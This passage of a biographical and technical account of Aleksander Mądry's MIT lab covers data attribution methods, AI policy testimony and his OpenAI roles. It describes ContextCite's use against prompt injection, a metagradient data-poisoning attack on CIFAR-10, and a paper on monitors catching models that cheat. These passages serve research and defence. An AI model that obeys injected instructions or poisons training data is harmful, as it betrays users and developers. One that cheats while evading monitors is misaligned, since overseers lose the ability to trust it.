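The second term penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero, on the assumption that most training examples have little effect on a given target. The constant λ controls the penalty's strength. The penalty is important in practice because each datamodel has 50,000 weights, one for each CIFAR-10 training image. Datamodels fitted to 300,000 trained models without the penalty gave worse predictions than those fitted to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

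The group trained nearly four million networks on subsets of various sizes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite images. These included 300,000 small networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. The group used the same pool of models for every target image, since a trained model can be run on any number of images.

Even so, the experiment was practical only because each training run was very short. When a network is small, a graphics processor (GPU) can spend much of its time waiting for images to load. The lab's training library, FFCV, stores the dataset in a fast-to-read format and prepares the next images while the GPU works on the current ones. With FFCV, a machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs could train 40,000 CIFAR-10 models in a day, at 17 seconds per model on each GPU. At that rate, 300,000 models take about 60 GPU-days. *FFCV* (2023),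 the paper on the library, notes that it helps less when the data is already fast to load, as text is, or when the model is very large. The library therefore helped least with large language models, which are the most expensive to train.

To score the datamodels, the group drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 models on each and averaged their margins on every target. The correlation between these averages and the datamodels' predictions was above 0.99. Averaging removes most of the chance variation between training runs, which no datamodel could predict. Pooling many targets also raises the correlation, because some are easy whatever the training subset, but the group found a strong linear relationship for individual targets too.

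The group had fitted the datamodels only to random subsets, so removing selected images from the full training set was a harder test. The predicted effect of a removal is the sum of the removed images' weights. The group removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, chosen in five ways, and retrained. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images.

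Ilyas and colleagues then used the weights to estimate how few training images a correct prediction depends on. They studied 300 CIFAR-10 test images. For about half of these, removing a chosen set of about 250 training images or fewer, about 0.5% of the training set, was enough to make newly trained models misclassify the test image on average. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The group retrained models without the chosen images and confirmed the estimate for more than 90% of the 300. When it chose images with earlier attribution methods, it had to remove more than 600 to flip the same fifth, even with the best of those methods. Changing labels had a larger effect than removing images, and 35 wrong labels were enough to flip half of the predictions.

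The training images with the largest weights usually looked like the target. Some were near-copies of it, which showed that some test images had leaked into the training set. *Machine Learning through the Lens of Data*, an MIT thesis, describes two further uses. One is ModelDiff, which compares how two learning algorithms use the same data to find biases that only one of them has. The other is machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on a small part of its data.

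An obvious weakness of datamodels is that they add up the effects of training examples, even when those effects depend on each other. Suppose a target has two near-copies in the training set, and its margin is 1 if either copy is present and 0 if both are missing. The best linear fit over random halves of the training set gives each copy a weight of 0.5, so it predicts that removing one copy will lower the margin by 0.5, when the margin would not change. The group found that such cases did not spoil the predictions overall, but they can still mislead someone studying a particular example. The group also found that the best fraction of the data to include in each subset depended on the kind of removal.

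A datamodel also describes the average result of a training procedure rather than a single trained model. Two networks trained on the same data can disagree because of random choices during training, so the datamodel's weights may not explain why a particular network gave a particular answer.

### TRAK

In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had already applied influence functions, an older tool from statistics, to neural networks. An influence function estimates how a trained model's output would change if one training example counted slightly less. It uses the gradients of the loss on the training example and on the target, together with a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. This avoids retraining, so it takes much less computation. But the matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it, and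 the theory assumes a well-behaved loss, which neural networks do not have.

In March 2023, the lab released TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), which was designed to be nearly as accurate as datamodels while requiring an amount of computation closer to that of influence functions. It replaces the network with a simpler model for which the effect of removing a training example is easy to calculate.

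It first writes the network's output on an example z as f(z; θ) = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Near the trained parameters θ*, this output is roughly linear:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*) · (θ − θ*)

The network now behaves like logistic regression, a standard statistical model, with the gradient ∇f as its list of input features. That list has one entry per parameter, or about 110 million for the language model BERT-base. TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list, φ(z), typically with a few thousand entries. Such random projections approximately preserve the inner products between vectors, which the later calculation uses.

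For logistic regression, statisticians already had a good approximation to the effect of leaving out one example. TRAK uses a simplified version of it. The score of training example i for the target z is

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z_i) · (1 − p_i)

where the rows of Φ are the projected gradients of all the training examples, and p_i is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example i. TRAK repeats the calculation for several models, each trained on a different random subset, and averages the results.

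For example, suppose that the projection leaves one number per example. The target has the value 1, and three training examples have the values 2, 1 and −1, so ΦᵀΦ is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the network gives their correct labels probabilities of 90%, 40% and 60%, the scores are 2/6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.03, 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.10 and −1/6 × 0.4 ≈ −0.07. The first example has the gradient most in line with the target's, but the network already classifies it confidently, so it has less effect than the second. The third score is negative, which means that the example makes the network less likely to classify the target correctly.

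The lab judged TRAK, like datamodels, by how well its scores predicted the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. It compared methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and QNLI, a task in which BERT decides whether a sentence answers a question. For the same amount of computing, TRAK predicted these outputs better than earlier methods, including influence functions. With a handful of trained models, it could match methods that needed thousands.

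The software's documentation, *TRAK*, puts the cost of the BERT task at about two hours on a machine with eight A100s, or 16 GPU-hours.

TRAK's scores are still additive, so they handle near-copies in the training data no better than datamodels do. They also rely on a linear approximation that holds only near the trained parameters. TRAK requires training a handful of models, which is easy when each takes minutes but expensive when a single training run costs millions of dollars.

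The lab applied TRAK to CLIP, which matches images with text, and to a version of the language model mT5 with 300 million parameters. TRAK is much harder to apply to pretraining, the stage in which a large language model learns from a huge body of general text. If the training set has a billion documents and each needs 4,000 numbers of four bytes, the projected gradients take up 16 terabytes for each model that TRAK averages over. Most researchers also cannot retrain a large model many times to check the scores.

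A Google study, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), showed that gradient-based attribution can nevertheless work at this scale. It used a single model with 8 billion parameters and searched a training set of more than 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) without narrowing it down first. The method was better than its rivals at finding the passages that most influenced the model's factual answers. But BM25, an old search technique that only compares words, was better at finding passages that stated the facts. An influential passage may only make a type of answer more likely, for instance by repeating a common name. Anyone who wants a source for a model's claim may therefore do better with a search engine, while attribution is more useful for predicting how a change in the data would affect the model.

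Researchers can also measure the effect of data on small models and assume that large ones will respond similarly. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) and found that the effects are largely consistent across model sizes, though not identical.

### Madry's policy work

Madry also became involved in AI policy, co-chairing the AI Policy Forum with Asu Ozdaglar, the head of MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, and Luis Videgaray of the MIT Sloan School of Management. MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing set up the forum in late 2020 to bring together people from government, business and universities to turn general principles about AI into workable rules. In the MIT News interview *Global challenges surrounding the deployment of AI*, Madry stressed that AI is the product of people's design decisions. Madry said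 that business incentives drive most of these decisions, so laws and industry standards have a large role.

On 8 March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Madry testified before the US House subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. In his *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), he applied several of the lab's themes to the new chatbots, writing that they still relied too heavily on their training data. When asked whether a pound of feathers or two pounds of gold weighs more, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, probably because the data so often includes a well-known riddle in which the weights are equal.

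Madry also warned the subcommittee against thinking of chatbots as human. Some laws require whoever makes a decision to explain it to the person affected. A chatbot that makes such a decision can produce a fluent explanation on request, but the explanation need not describe how it reached the decision. A law that accepted such explanations would give people very little protection.

The longest part of the statement was about what Madry called the AI supply chain. Only a few companies can afford to build large base models such as GPT, and many others build products on top of them. If a base model were biased against graduates of a particular high school, every hiring tool built on it could inherit the bias, and those graduates might struggle to find work anywhere. It would also be unclear whether the employer, the seller of the tool or the developer of the base model was responsible. Madry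 argued that ordinary software works well in many layers, but that AI systems can change each other's behaviour in unpredictable ways and come with no performance guarantees. He used hypothetical examples, not measurements of real supply chains.

Madry told the subcommittee that government should not "abdicate" its role and leave the future of AI to large technology companies, according to MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress*. He had begun a leave from MIT to work at OpenAI by 13 June, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. He said he was speaking only for himself, as a member of the MIT faculty.

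Madry's Senate testimony, a second *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), was about persuasion and fraud. He warned that one person could use chatbots to run a campaign of individual conversations that had previously needed many volunteers. He proposed labels for AI-generated content, and rules modeled on those against money laundering that would require AI companies to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. He also cited his lab's technique for "immunizing" photographs against AI editing, which protects people by adding adversarial perturbations, changes too small to see that disrupt the editing model. He said the technique needed much more work and that no such technical tool would be foolproof.

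## The lab during Madry's years at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Madry's leave from MIT probably began around the end of the spring 2023 term. His home page lists an algorithms course from that term as the last one he taught, and he was on leave by the Senate hearing of 13 June. His doctoral students stayed at MIT and kept publishing with him. Most of their work extended the group's earlier methods for tracing a model's output back to its causes.

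### Madry's roles at OpenAI

In October 2023 OpenAI announced a Preparedness team, headed by Madry, to assess catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The team's first framework, published that December, rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated above "medium" with its safeguards in place.

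Between those two announcements, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Madry reportedly resigned the same day, along with the researchers Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor. Altman and Madry both returned within a week.

In July 2024 Madry moved from the Preparedness team to research on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Accounts differ on whether this was a demotion. The Information first reported the move under the headline *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Altman wrote that Madry was working on a new and very important research project, and that two colleagues were taking over the team as part of unifying the company's safety work. OpenAI added that Madry would still work on safety. Neither account gives a reason for the move that an outsider could check.

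Madry announced on 21 May 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI for a new venture on the economic effects of AI. AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which summarizes a report by The Verge, dates his move to reasoning research to "last summer", which would mean 2025, but he moved in 2024.

On 1 November, Money.pl's *Polak wraca do giganta AI* (2026) reported that he was returning to OpenAI to work on the dangers of AI alongside Pachocki, who is now its chief scientist. A week later, WP Wiadomości's *Prof. Mądry o sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) described the job as looking after the safety of the most powerful models. Money.pl's *"Nikt nie jest przygotowany". Polak wrócił do OpenAI i ostrzega* (2026) reported that Pachocki had just published an essay on the pace of AI development in which he wrote that he feared nobody was prepared.

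Madry seems to have kept his professorship, but the terms are not public. MIT CSAIL's theory group still listed him as a member in July 2026, and Money.pl described him as an MIT professor in November. In August 2026 his home page still said he was on leave at OpenAI, but he had left the company in May, so he had probably not updated it.

### ContextCite

When a chatbot answers a question about the news, it often retrieves articles first and adds them to its prompt as context. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find which parts of the context caused the model to write a particular statement.

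This differs from asking the model for citations, which are supposed to identify passages that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and gets a fact wrong, that sentence caused the answer, even though there may be no passage that supports it. If the model drew on something it learned in training, nothing in the context caused the answer, and every part of the context should get a low score.

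ContextCite applies the idea behind datamodels to the prompt:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them, and compute the probability p that the model would give its original response to what is left.
3. Repeat this with different random selections, at least 32 times in the group's tests.
4. Fit a linear function that predicts log(p/(1 − p)) from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

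The group predicted the log-odds of the response, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of its probability p, because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1 and the output of a linear function does not. Suppose p is 90% with the full context, a log-odds of about 2.2, and falls to 50%, a log-odds of 0, whenever sentence A is missing. If no other sentence makes a difference, A gets a weight of about 2.2 and the rest get about 0.

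The fitting step uses the same penalty that datamodels use to set most weights to zero. The group found that a typical statement depends on only a few sentences even when the context is long, so this penalty suits the problem. In one example, the language model Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Only two of the sentences mattered much, and 32 random deletions were enough to find them.

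Deleting one sentence at a time instead would take 98 runs here and can miss a cause. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. ContextCite's random deletions sometimes remove both, so it divides the credit between them, as datamodels do with near-copies in the training data.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarize. They deleted the sentences with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative. One alternative used the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini,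 so attention is an unreliable guide.

The group then tried three applications, the first two with Llama-3-8B. The model was substantially better at judging whether its own answer was correct when it saw only the top-scoring sentences instead of the whole context. Its answers also improved when it answered again using only those sentences.

The third application was to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. The group proposed using the ranking to choose which passages a person should inspect. It is not an automatic detector, because some sentence ranks first in every context, including harmless ones.

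Shah, Andrew Ilyas and Madry also used simple models of this kind to attribute predictions to components inside a network.

### Choosing training data

Datamodels can also help to choose training data. In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) treated the choice as an optimization problem, looking for the subset of candidate data that would give the best performance on given target tasks with a given training method. A linear datamodel makes this easy, because the best subset of a given size contains the examples with the most favourable weights. The method reliably improved language models on the target tasks. It also helped on other tasks when the target tasks resembled them.

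*DsDm* relies on estimates of each example's effect that become less accurate as the selection moves away from the data used to make them. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) instead computed the effect exactly for small changes, and recomputed it after each revision of the dataset.

A metagradient shows how a finished model's performance changes with a choice made before or during training, such as the learning rate or the weight of each training example, whereas an ordinary gradient shows how the loss changes with the model's parameters. The metagradient is the gradient of φ(A(z)) with respect to z, where z is the list of choices, A(z) is the resulting model and φ measures its performance.

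For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0, and is trained on two examples with targets 3 and −1. The loss on each example is half the squared distance between θ and the target, multiplied by the example's weight, which is initially 1. One gradient step with step size 0.5 moves θ to 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. If the target for a test example is 2, the test loss is ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5.

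By the chain rule, the metagradient is −1.5 for the first example's weight and 0.5 for the second's, so increasing the first weight would lower the test loss and increasing the second would raise it.

Real training takes thousands of steps, and the chain rule has to run backwards through all of them. Standard software stores every intermediate result to do this, which would take terabytes even for the small MNIST digits. Storing only the state of the model after each step uses less memory, but still too much for a large model.

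The group's algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. It divides training into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then divides the segments in the same way, beginning with the last. For T steps, it keeps about k · log_k(T) states and runs the training 1 + log_k(T) times. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, it needs about 30 saved states instead of 1,000, and four training runs. The repeated runs must match the original exactly, so the group fixed the order of the data and every other source of randomness. REPLAY can handle models with billions of parameters.

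Exact metagradients were useless for many standard training setups, where they were often infinite. A tiny change in the data could make training proceed quite differently, so the gradient didn't predict the effect of a larger change. Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for "metasmooth" setups, in which this doesn't happen. To test a setup, they trained with it three times, on the original data and on data shifted by one and then two small steps in the same direction. They then checked whether the two steps moved the trained parameters the same way. Wider networks, smaller final outputs and a different position for batch normalization all helped, though accuracy fell slightly.

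To choose training data, the method starts from a random selection and computes the metagradient to find how giving each example slightly more weight would change the loss on the target tasks. It adds a copy of an example if more weight would lower the loss, and removes a copy if more weight would raise it. Each round changes only a random share of the examples. The method then trains a new model and repeats these steps.

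The group entered the smallest division of DataComp, a competition in which everyone trains the same kind of image-and-text model and only the choice of data differs. The data it chose improved on unfiltered data by about twice as much as the previous leader's had. The group had guided its choice with spare examples from some of the competition's test tasks, so the result shows how well the method works for goals known in advance and is weaker evidence about unforeseen uses.

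The gains were smaller when the group chose instruction data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The model scored 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks after training on the selected data, compared with 35.2% after training on everything. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 42.5% instead of 41.2%. LESS, an earlier selection method, reached 35.2% and 41.8% on the same tests. The group's method also showed signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because it adjusted 270,679 counts to suit a handful of target examples.

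Metagradients can also help an attacker make a model worse by altering some of its training images, which is called data poisoning. PGD instead alters the image that a finished model classifies. By corrupting a small fraction of CIFAR-10's training images, the group reduced a network's overall accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. The group's attack assumes that the attacker knows how the victim will train the model.

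### MAGIC

The metagradient for the weights of the training examples is the influence function, which earlier methods, including TRAK, could only approximate for neural networks. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used REPLAY to compute it and so predict how a model would change if some training data were removed. They did the work at MIT, although Ilyas had moved to Stanford before they released it. Madry is not an author, but they thank him for his comments.

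Datamodels and TRAK predict average results, but Ilyas and Engstrom wanted to know how a particular model would have turned out with different data. They fixed all the randomness in training so that only the data could cause a difference between two runs.

MAGIC assumes that the effect of changing a training example's weight is proportional to the size of the change, so its predictions are very good for small changes and get worse for large ones. In the one-parameter case, it predicts that reducing the second training example's weight from 1 to 0.9 will lower the test loss by 0.05, and the actual drop is 0.049. It predicts that removing the example completely will lower the loss by 0.5, but the actual drop is 0.375.

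In each experiment, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained the model, and compared the actual losses on test examples with the predicted ones. They tested MAGIC against two existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC (a more elaborate approximation of the influence function). When they removed 1% of CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the existing methods. For Gemma-2B, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude. MAGIC was less accurate when as much as 20% of the data was removed.

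Predicting the effect of removing 1% of the data is a much harder test for TRAK than the one in its own paper, which used large random subsets. Removing so little data changes the output much less, so random differences between training runs can easily hide the effect. Some of the gap between TRAK and MAGIC therefore reflects Ilyas and Engstrom's new question, though MAGIC's near-perfect scores show that the effect can be predicted accurately.

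MAGIC's main drawback is that it needs a separate calculation for every output it explains. Each calculation takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one A100 for CIFAR-10, so explaining 1,000 outputs would take about 250 hours. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for a single output, but their running time hardly rises as outputs are added, so they become faster at between 20 and 100 outputs.

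MAGIC also requires metasmooth training. A simple way to get it is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method cannot account for the data used in those steps.

### Platinum benchmarks

The group also returned to label errors, which it had studied in ImageNet in 2020. Language models now scored very high on many older tests, and developers tended to regard those tests as solved. But if 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 97%, and a model that gets 2% of the questions wrong would score about 95%. Developers could easily blame the second model's whole shortfall on the answer key and overlook its own mistakes.

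In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions. They called the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a reliable model should make no mistakes.

The leading models of early 2025 still made mistakes, even on elementary school math word problems. The group found kinds of problem that the models repeatedly got wrong, so the mistakes were not all random. Models have since improved so much that the results are of little use in judging current ones. The argument about answer keys still applies to any test on which scores are near the maximum.

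### The group and its alumni

Madry's students led these projects. Benjamin Cohen-Wang, Harshay Shah and Kristian Georgiev shared first authorship of the ContextCite paper, and Logan Engstrom, Ilyas and Benjamin Chen shared first authorship of the metagradient paper. Joshua and Edward Vendrow led the work on platinum benchmarks, with Sara Beery of MIT as a coauthor. Madry is the last author on all three papers, the usual place for the head of a lab. The US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy helped fund both ContextCite and MAGIC.

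The researchers who had built datamodels were leaving the lab by 2025. Ilyas went to Stanford's statistics department and then to Carnegie Mellon University. Engstrom described himself on his home page as a final-year doctoral student, still advised by Madry. Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar, who had led much of the work on robustness and ImageNet, had left earlier. Both were postdocs at Stanford before joining OpenAI.

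Madry co-wrote some papers in these years at OpenAI rather than with the lab. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests how well AI agents do in machine-learning competitions. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) studies whether one model can catch another cheating by reading its written reasoning. Both depended on OpenAI's models and staff. The lab's papers from the same period mostly used small or openly available models, which its students could retrain or examine internally.

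### Madry on AI and mathematics

In November 2026 Madry told a Polish interviewer that one of OpenAI's models had solved several hundred open problems in theoretical computer science, the field in which he began. He had worked on one of them for years without success. He assumed its solution had taken many AI agents and enormous computing resources, but the model had needed only 15 minutes. "It's a totally different league," he said, according to WP Tech's *Prof. Mądry nie ma złudzeń. "Matematyka się skończyła"* (2026).

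Madry said he could not imagine mathematicians competing with the models in the next six months or later. He compared mathematicians to chess players, who have been unable to beat the best programs for years, and called mathematics without AI "just a hobby". He also thinks the era of outstanding individuals working alone for years on a hard problem is ending. WP Tech did not name the problem that the model solved, so it is unclear whether it was one of the flow problems that made Madry's reputation.
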